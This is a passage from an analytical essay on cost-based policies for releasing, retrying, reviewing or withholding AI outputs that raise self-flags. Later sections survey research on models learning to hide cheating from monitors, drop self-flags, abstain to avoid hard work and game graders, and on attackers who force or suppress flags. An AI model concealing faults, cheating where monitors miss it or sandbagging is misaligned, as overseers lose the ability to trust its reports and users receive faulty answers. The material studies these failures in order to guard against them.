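If errors are accidents, a retry is worth it at all three levels. If the model repeats its errors, a retry helps only at the 30-minute level, where the system can release the 61% of second answers that are not flagged, 15% of which are faulty, and withhold the rest. This loses slightly less time on average than sending every flagged answer to a reviewer, and it needs no reviewers. At the 400-minute level, even an unflagged second answer is too risky to release.

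A retry is more useful when precision is low. With precision at 14% and *L* at 30, retrying cuts the expected loss from 4.2 minutes to 1.8 even if the model repeats its errors, because most of the flagged answers were sound and their replacements usually aren't flagged. This assumes that a false flag on one attempt doesn't make a false flag on the next more likely.

The retry can also use more computation than the first attempt. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models at different reasoning effort settings. Starting at the lowest setting and moving to the highest only after a check found the answer wrong succeeded at least as often as always using the highest. It also cost less for most of the proprietary models. But the check was a reliable outside test, and a self-flag that misses a fifth of the faults would leave more of the errors from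 the low-effort attempts uncorrected.

Handing uncertain answers to a larger model doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained to read clinical trials passed its least confident answers to a general model with 31 billion parameters. The pair's estimated accuracy was lower than the small model's alone at every hand-over rate tested, so Li turned the hand-over off.

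Retrying an action is riskier than regenerating an answer. If a payment request times out, the payment may still have gone through, and a second request could pay twice. Some services accept a key that lets them recognise a repeated request and ignore it. In *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt also contained a useless key labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when that key was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Ordinary software, rather than the model, should therefore supply the key.

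### If precision falls or reviewers are scarce

Halving the flag's precision doubles both switching points.

| Flag precision | Release and log if a fault costs less than | Withhold if a fault costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 93% (flagged twice) | 4.8 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 46% | 9.7 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 23% | 19 minutes | 88 minutes |
| 14% | 32 minutes | 144 minutes |
| 1% | 445 minutes | 2,000 minutes |

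Between the two figures, review loses the least time on average. The best responses to faults that lose 5, 30 and 400 minutes are the same at 23% as at 46%. At 14%, the best response to the 30-minute fault changes from review to release.

A shortage of reviewers changes the decision sooner. With *L* at 30, the expected cost of reviewing all 875 answers is about 4,700 minutes a day, including 3,500 minutes of staff time, compared with 5,250 for withholding them. Withholding becomes the better choice if a reviewer's minute is worth over 16% more than a user's, or if waiting for the reviewer is worse for the user than losing about 40 seconds.

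An operator with room for only 96 reviews a day should choose the cases where a review saves the most time compared with the next-best response, which aren't always the cases with the most harmful faults. When a wrong answer loses the user 400 minutes but the user can look the answer up, withholding it is already better than reviewing it. In the earlier example of the court deadline, though, having no answer lost the user 300 minutes. Releasing the answer then loses an expected 183 minutes and reviewing it loses 22, so four minutes of a reviewer's time saves 161. In the ordinary 30-minute case, a review saves less than one minute.

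### Keeping the costs out of the prompt

If an operator describes the costs to a model and lets it choose, the choice may depend heavily on which model it is. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked whether to act on it or pass it to a person. GPT-5-mini began to act more often than not at 53% accuracy, while Llama 3.3 70B would still have escalated most cases at 100%.

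If a wrong action costs four times as much as a review, a model should act when its accuracy is above 75%. Telling Qwen3.5-9B this ratio raised its share of correct decisions only from 62% to 64%. Also letting it reason raised the share to 79%. Fine-tuning raised it to nearly 100%, but the prompt stated the accuracy, so the model had learned a calculation that one line of code can do.

Stating the costs of errors in the prompt can also distort a model's probability estimate. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four models how likely software patches were to fail. When the prompt described approving a bad patch as ten times as costly as rejecting a good one, instead of equally costly, the estimate for the same patch changed by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. This exceeded ordinary variation between runs by 2 to 7 points, and for one model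 the excess could have been chance.

The effect on decisions was clearer. The models' own decisions under the 10:1 prompt had a cost of 1.4 to 3.7 units per issue, compared with 1 unit for rejecting every patch. When Kudum and colleagues instead asked for probabilities under equal costs and applied the 10:1 rule in code, the cost fell to between 1.0 and 1.13, a large improvement but still no better than rejecting every patch.

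Calculating expected costs doesn't help much if the model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its output is correct. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) set the cost of sending a support ticket to the wrong team at 5 and of having a person sort it at 1, so a system should route a ticket itself only if it is at least 80% confident. A simple classifier trained on 33,486 tickets cut the average cost from 0.76 to 0.47 by passing uncertain tickets to people. Seven of eight set-ups with prompted language models never reached 80% confidence after recalibration, so they passed every ticket to a person. Before recalibration, one of the seven had reported 100% confidence on every ticket but was right on 46%.

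The classifier did best with a threshold of 0.60, not 0.80. Its scores were evidently too low, and it was right about 80% of the time on tickets it scored at 0.60. An operator should therefore choose the threshold by calculating costs on past cases rather than putting a raw score into the formula.

### Policies for real systems

Some organisations find it easier to name an error rate they can accept than to price an error. The READY framework from Scale AI, which Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, describe, starts from such a target and finds the cheapest policy that meets it. If the system handles a share *c* of the cases alone and gets a share *a* of those right, and reviewers get a share *h* of the others right, its reliability is

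*ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*.

Reviews cost money, so the cheapest policy is the one with the highest *c* that still meets the target. Chatrath and colleagues tested this approach on 750 past clinical audits, with questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each of 16 AI systems gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The researchers chose a confidence threshold on half of the cases, aiming five points above the target, and checked it on the other half. A policy passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval also met the target.

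GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to review and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because its confidence better separated right verdicts from wrong ones. GLM-5.2 would have needed to send just 10.9%, with an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it failed because the lower end of its interval was 72.5%, below the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values and could pass only by sending every case to a person.

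The weak point is *h*, because no clinicians reviewed the cases and Chatrath and colleagues assumed that they would get 90% right. They report how far this figure could fall before each policy failed, and even the most robust policy needed clinicians to get 66% right. In the photograph experiment, people would have been right on about 60% of the cases the classifier deferred, and at that rate none of the 16 policies would have passed.

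In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) asked how much a human review can cost before it stops being worthwhile. They used 15 datasets on subjects such as credit defaults and truck failures, where dangerous cases are rare. Conventional classifiers deferred a case to a person when they couldn't narrow the possible labels to one. The break-even cost of a review is the harm that deferring prevents, divided by the share of cases deferred.

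When a false alarm cost 1, raising the cost of a missed case from 5 to 50 raised the break-even price from 0.82 to 4.35. The price rose proportionally less than the cost of a missed case, probably because the automatic system in the comparison also became more cautious. The savings disappeared once reviewers got at least 18% of the cases wrong. That error rate is close to the limit in the assistant's 30-minute case, although the costs differ.

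The study's summary table gives the preferred method an average cost of 0.021 while it defers 72% of cases, which is possible only if a review costs less than 0.03. At a more realistic review cost of 0.5, Singh and colleagues report an average cost of 0.313, which is still 39% lower than the 0.510 for an automatic threshold tuned to the same costs.

The translation service that Yu describes follows fixed rules instead of making such a calculation. For longer passages, it rejects a result that keeps fewer than 70% of the paragraphs and is less than 15% as long as the source. Yu added this rule after one saved document turned out to have only 600 of its 629 paragraphs. The service sends a rejected passage to another model and reserves ten seconds for the conventional program it uses as a last resort.

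Rules like these cap the worst case. When Yu replayed one sequence of failures, an older version of the service made 104 requests. Excluding retired models and models it had already tried reduced this to 32. But Yu hasn't measured the trade-offs between cost, delay and quality, so nobody knows whether a second attempt by the same model would often have been worthwhile. An operator can use the expected-cost calculation to set such limits, then run the system on the fixed rules.

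### Harms that nobody can price

The operator often doesn't need to decide exactly how many wasted minutes would be as bad as a wrong medicine dose, a comparison many people will object to. Anyone who agrees that a wrong dose is worse than losing 44 minutes can conclude that the assistant should withhold a flagged dose if the patient can ask a pharmacist.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports that, on high-risk tasks, adding only a verifier cut wrongly approved outputs by 48 percentage points and raised verified successes by 6.6 points at little cost. The added successes would have justified the verifier even if wrong approvals did no harm. A fuller set-up lowered verified successes by 4 points, so whether to use it depended on how much harm a wrong approval would do.

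Every policy implies a figure for how bad a fault is, even if the operator refuses to set one. An operator that releases answers with a 20% chance of a fault, when it could have had them reviewed, is treating a fault as less bad than losing 22 minutes. If even a rough figure seems offensive, Chatrath and colleagues allow a separate cap on the probability of a severe failure, and the operator then chooses only among policies that stay within the cap. The cap is also a value judgement, but people can debate it directly.

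### Costs that fall on users

The more serious practical problem is that the operator pays for reviews while users bear most of the harm. In the assistant's accounts, releasing or withholding a flagged answer costs nothing, while reviewing it costs four minutes of wages. An operator that counts only its own costs would therefore never pay for a review.

A company accounts for some of the harm its errors do to users when it counts the customers it loses. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) based the cost of a content moderation error on the business a company would lose when users left because of it, and the cost of a review on moderators' wages. A review cost about 64% as much as an error, so it was worthwhile only if the model was more than about 64% likely to be wrong. The cost of an error leaves out the harm to people who see a violent video but stay on the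 platform. If the harm to users were as large as the company's own loss, counting it too would double the cost of an error and lower the threshold to about 32%.

The calculation is sound only if *L* and the loss from giving no answer include everyone's losses. An operator could publish its figures so that users and regulators can see whose losses it left out.

### Actions that nobody can undo

*Metis AI* (2026) argues that expected value is the wrong tool when an error can do unlimited harm and can't be undone. A simpler problem is that the calculation needs probabilities nobody can measure. If deleting a database by mistake would lose people 100,000 minutes, a 0.001% chance of doing so loses one minute on average and a 0.1% chance loses 100. A four-minute review is worthwhile only in the second case, and no self-flag is accurate enough to distinguish the two. The model may also raise no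 flag before it acts, as when PocketOS's agent admitted its mistake only after it had deleted the data.

For such actions, a rule based on what the action does is safer than one based on the model's confidence. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' tool calls into five classes, from those that change nothing to those that nobody can reverse. By default, their software refers calls in the three least reversible classes to a person and treats unrecognised calls as irreversible. An action counts as fully reversible only if the earlier state is on record, the agent can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

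Applied to 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, the rule would have triggered about 1.6 approval requests per run. People could read that many, but an agent used all day would generate many more. The rule also depends on someone classifying each tool correctly. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI's help, only 75 matched the draft list and 67 were higher. People can at least spot such errors in advance, which is usually not possible with a misjudged probability.

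Undoing an action can itself do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes that someone had made after the agent's edit. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) usefully narrows the question to whether an action can be undone within a fixed budget. An operator could count an action as reversible only if the worst case takes less than an hour to repair.

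A system can use both fixed rules and a calculation. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then approves low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. The system can use the calculation to help decide which reversible actions count as low-risk, but the result shouldn't override a block.

The table below combines these results, using the assistant's costs. The retry rows assume that the model repeats its errors, which is the less favourable case.

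| Cost of a released fault | Can someone undo the harm? | Flag precision | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Yes | 46% or less | Release and log |
| 30 minutes | Yes | 14–46% | Retry once; release the second answer if it has no flag, otherwise withhold |
| 30 minutes, retry impossible | Yes | 46% | Review, or withhold if reviewers are busy |
| 30 minutes, retry impossible | Yes | 14% | Release and log |
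| 400 minutes, user has another source | In part | 14–46% | Withhold and point to the source |
| 400 minutes, user has no other source | In part | 14–46% | Review; if nobody is free, release with a clear warning |
| 400 minutes | In part | 1% | Release and log |
| Too large or uncertain to estimate | No | Any, even with no flag | Block if forbidden; otherwise hold until a person approves |

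## When someone gains by raising or hiding flags

The calculations so far assume that flags depend only on the output. But a flag can stop a payment, delay a loan or take four minutes of a reviewer's time, so some people have a reason to cause flags and others to prevent them. Training can also make a model flag too much or too little if flags affect its reward.

### Outsiders who force flags

If a system passes doubtful cases to a person, an outsider can stop it from working by making every case look doubtful, without having to make it give wrong answers.

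In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) measured this in an AI agent that schedules engine maintenance. A predictor estimates an engine's remaining life from sensor readings, and a monitor compares each estimate with earlier ones for the same engine. Remaining life can't rise, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use, so the monitor sends the case to a human planner if the estimate jumps. In normal use, the monitor sent 2.7% of cases to the planner. When the researchers altered the sensor readings to trigger it, it sent 96.1%.

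The monitor is external, so its alarms aren't self-flags, but a flood of either would have the same effect on the people who review them. The attack caused no wrong maintenance decisions. If each escalation costs $45, as the researchers assumed, the attack raised the cost of planners' time from about $1.20 per decision to about $43.

Earlier research often ignored the harm an attacker can do by making a model abstain. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) did not penalise a model for abstaining on an input that an attacker had altered, because a car that stops safely does less harm than one that misreads a sign. This is reasonable for one car, but much less so for a whole fleet.

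Arunkumar and colleagues point out that forced abstention is at least "loud", meaning that the attacker gives up secrecy. An operator who knows the normal escalation rate can treat a sharp rise as a sign of attack. They suggest an automatic alarm on the rate and a limit on escalations from each machine, but they have not tested either.

A smaller attack would be harder to notice. The assistant in the running example averages 875 flags a day. If flags occur independently, the daily number typically varies by about 28 either way, and an alarm set at 960 would go off by chance about once every two years. An outsider who added 40 flags a day would set it off only about once every 18 days. If those flags all looked severe, they would take up 40 of the reviewer's 96 daily review slots. An alarm set at 930 would usually reveal the attack within a few days, but the operator would have to investigate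 a false alarm every five or six weeks. Real flags tend to come in clusters, so the trade-off would be worse in practice.

Limiting how many flags each account can send to reviewers would stop one attacker from filling the queue, but a customer with many real problems would also reach the limit. The system should hold flagged outputs over the limit rather than release them. Otherwise, an attacker could reach the limit on purpose to get a bad output past review.

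Attackers may also want fewer flags. Rabanser (2025) shows in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that manipulating a model's uncertainty can hide its errors, so a manipulated model may express no uncertainty. An alarm for high flag rates won't detect this. Random audits of unflagged answers can, but checking 2,000 answers took about 133 hours in the earlier example.

Users can also try to exploit flags. A confession may describe something the model decided not to tell the user, so a user who could imitate the operator's request for a confession might get the model to reveal it. Developers can train the model to accept such requests only through a channel that users can't write to, and send the confession only to the operator. This also prevents honest users from asking for a confession. The confession should also leave out the withheld material, since a reviewer usually needs to know only that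 the model withheld something and why.

### Operators who use doubt as a pretext

A lender that wants to avoid certain applicants could reject them, but a regulator might notice. The lender could instead have its model mark them as "uncertain" and send them into a long review that many will abandon. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Confidential Guardian* that this is technically feasible by retraining models to be less confident about a chosen group while still making the same predictions about almost everyone.

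| What the model predicts | Group given false doubt | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after | Audit time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a borrower will repay | Under 35, with a credit score below 600, seeking a home improvement loan | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.9%, 2.9% | 0.4 seconds |
| Whether a person earns over $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 85.0%, 84.9% | 1.1%, 2.3% | 0.7 seconds |
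| Age from a photograph | White men | 56.9%, 57.0% | 6.7%, 17.3% | 333 seconds |

An auditor who checked only accuracy would miss the manipulation, but it shows up in the *calibration error*, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The loan model was correct for 94% of the applicants in the chosen group, but the retraining had pushed its confidence in those predictions towards 60%.

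The chosen group made up only 2% of all applicants, so the overall error rose by just two percentage points. In the confidence range where the retraining had put the group, the gap was 11 points. Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose an audit that checks each confidence range separately.

The auditor supplies cases with known outcomes and sets the largest gap it will accept. The lender could cheat by inventing confidence scores, so it must provide a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a claim without revealing anything else. The proof shows that the scores came from the model the lender had committed to and that no gap exceeds the limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

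With 1,000 test cases, the proof would take about seven minutes for the loan model but nearly four days for the photograph model. Both models are much smaller than a large language model, so this audit isn't yet practical for chatbots. The auditor's test cases must also include enough people from the affected group. When the researchers removed those people from the test data, the manipulation became much harder to detect.

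Failing the audit doesn't prove bad intent, because a model can be badly calibrated by accident. A lender could also pass the audit while treating a group unfairly. It might never have collected enough data on the group, in which case the model's high uncertainty would be justified, or it might set a stricter threshold for the group without changing the model. Regulators should therefore compare how often the system withholds a decision from each group as well. This requires data on group membership, which some lenders don't collect, and regulators would still need to find out why one group has more decisions withheld before calling it discrimination.

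### What training does to flags

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward, so its flagging will change if flags affect the reward, even without any intention to deceive.

The simplest mistake is to let flags lower the reward. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) mathematically models a similar case, in which the developer withholds the reward whenever a monitor detects cheating. If the monitor detects 80% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating, an AI that cheats keeps the reward 70% of the time by hiding it, compared with 20% by cheating openly. Training therefore favours hidden over open cheating unless the drawbacks of hiding outweigh that gain. In Hochberg's model, withholding the reward restores honest work on tasks the AI is confident it can solve, but on impossible tasks it stops hidden cheating only if the monitor catches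 nearly all of it. Nobody has measured these quantities in the training of a real language model.

Hiding a self-flag is even easier than hiding cheating, because the model only has to leave out a sentence. If training rewards a flagged fault even slightly less than an unflagged one, it will tend to remove the flag. This could happen by accident if a developer trained on user ratings and users rated flagged answers lower. Hochberg reports that OpenAI leaves the reward unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample, because a penalty might teach the model concealment.

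Leaving flags out of the reward isn't enough to preserve them. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles and rewarded only correct solutions. The runs differed only in random choices such as the order of the puzzles. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Two developers who used the same training method could get similarly capable models with very different flag recall.

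Part of the problem is that the reward applies to the whole response, so the low reward for a failed answer also discourages the admission at the end of it. In a small pilot, shielding the admission from this low reward raised the admission rate by 19 percentage points, but larger tests showed no reliable reduction in the variation between runs. A penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour on failed answers worked better and roughly halved the variation, but the small models lost some ability. Their solve rate on a path-finding task was about 8 percentage points lower. Some other model families varied much less between runs, so developers should measure flag recall again after each training run instead of assuming either result.

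Flags that lead to easy retries have the opposite effect. Suppose a flag sends the question to a stronger model that is right 95% of the time, and the developer rewards only the final answer. Flagging then raises the expected reward whenever the first answer is less than 95% likely to be right, so training would favour flagging even an answer with a 90% chance of being correct. Deducting 0.45 of a reward for each retry would lower the threshold to 50%. Retrying with the same model encourages less excessive flagging, because a flag raises the expected reward only when the first answer is less likely to be right than a new attempt.

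### Flags that let a model skip hard work

A model rewarded for saying "I don't know" can also learn to stop trying. *TIAR* (2026) points out that abstaining is the better choice whenever its reward exceeds the expected reward for an attempt. With TruthRL's scores (+1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer), this happens when the chance of being right is below 50%.

Training can miss that limit by a wide margin. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a scheme that rewarded right answers, penalised errors and gave nothing for abstaining. On 500 questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

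The training set also contained many questions that the model usually got wrong, so answering everything lost points on average. Training made the model less likely to answer in general, even when the questions were easy. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A developer could easily mistake the collapse for progress, because the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering.

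Rewarding accurate confidence can have the same result. Under one standard score, a model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30% confidence gets 0.79 on average, while a model that gives a useless answer and reports 0% confidence gets 1. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models trained with this score or another common one abstained on almost all the questions.

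Rewarding flags too heavily can also produce false ones. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two code models to judge whether programs were correct. They rewarded the answer "buggy" only if the model also gave an input that made the program fail, but rewarded "correct" without any check. When the reward for "buggy" was smaller on average, the models usually learned to call buggy programs correct. When it was three times as large as the reward for "correct", they called about half of the correct programs buggy. When it was twice as large, they judged correct programs about as well as before training.

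Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question and report its confidence during training, with a larger reward for being right than for being well calibrated. The operator applies a confidence threshold only after training. With this method, the small model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal activations, so they have not shown that the method works when a model states its confidence in words.

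This remedy doesn't suit tasks that really are impossible, where a developer wants the model to stop and say so. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward for refusing during training, lowering it when the model refuses too often and raising it when it refuses too rarely. That requires an estimate of how often the model should refuse.

Hochberg proposes rewarding reports that a task is impossible but checking some of them. Suppose a report earns the same reward as a solution, and the effort of solving the task offsets 30% of that reward. To make honest work the better choice on a task the AI knows it can solve, the developer then has to check more than 30% of reports and give no reward for those found to be false. Checking too many also does harm in Hochberg's model, because an AI that honestly but wrongly reports a task as impossible gets nothing if the report is checked. On tasks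 the AI is unsure about, hidden cheating can then earn more than reporting.

### Why honesty gets its own reward

OpenAI gives confessions a separate reward to avoid all these incentives, so a model that admits a fault isn't penalized, given an easier retry or excused from the task.

The drawback is that the developer can't take back the reward for a trick that fooled the grader, but can still use the confession to find and repair the weakness in the grader. In Hochberg's model, removing the reward for all cheating, whether or not a monitor detects it, never favours concealment. But developers can repair only the weaknesses they know about, and the remaining cheating may be the kind that neither monitors nor confessions reveal.

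The separate reward should probably be in place from the start. Feng and colleagues found that a direct reward could strengthen reports that still appeared sometimes, but couldn't bring back reports that had stopped, because there was nothing left to reward. In Hochberg's simulations, reports often failed to replace hidden cheating when the reward for them started at the same time as the penalty, but nearly always did when the reward started first.

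As of January 2026, Barak and colleagues had not yet tested whether their results hold at a larger scale. If a deployed system withholds answers that the model confesses are faulty, users may complain about the refusals, and a developer who trains the next model on those complaints would be punishing confessions again. To keep the two rewards separate, the developer has to remove the effects of flags from any user feedback it trains on, which means discarding some useful data.

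### Staff who are judged on flags

If a manager judges a team by how few answers its model flags and what share of those flags are correct, the team can improve both numbers by lowering the confidence an answer needs to be released. In Allahyar and colleagues' results, lowering it from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts the flags from 32 to 9 per 100 answers and raises the share that are correct from 47% to 65%. It also increases the number of wrong answers that reach users from 3.4 to 12.5 per 100.

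A team can end up hiding flags without anyone being dishonest, because each step can look like a sensible way to reduce false flags. Hochberg cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target.

In the maintenance study, Arunkumar and colleagues tried several limits on the share of normal cases that one version of their monitor could escalate. At the strictest limit, 1%, they had too few engines to calibrate that version, so it never raised an alarm.

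| Limit on escalating normal cases | Normal cases escalated | Staff cost per decision | Healthy-engine cases where a patient attacker could trigger needless maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | $0.00 | 100% |
| 5% | 3.0% | $1.33 | 87% |
| 10% | 6.4% | $2.90 | 84% |
| 20% | 16.5% | $7.44 | 78% |

A manager who saw only the middle two columns would choose the monitor that did nothing. Low counts can also mean that people aren't reporting problems. Hochberg cites a review from 2000 estimating that 50–96% of adverse events in medicine went unreported.

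The defence is to keep flag counts out of performance targets and judge the team on the faults that reach users. Managers still need the counts to decide how many reviewers to hire, but they shouldn't tie pay or promotion to them. Measuring the faults that reach users is slow and expensive. A flag count is available every day, while an audit of 2,000 unflagged answers might give one estimate a month.

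People outside the team should run the audit, because a team that grades its own misses can decide that borderline faults are acceptable. They should also recalculate the number of faults released whenever someone changes the threshold. Planting known faults among the audited answers would test the auditors too, as long as they can't tell which faults were planted.
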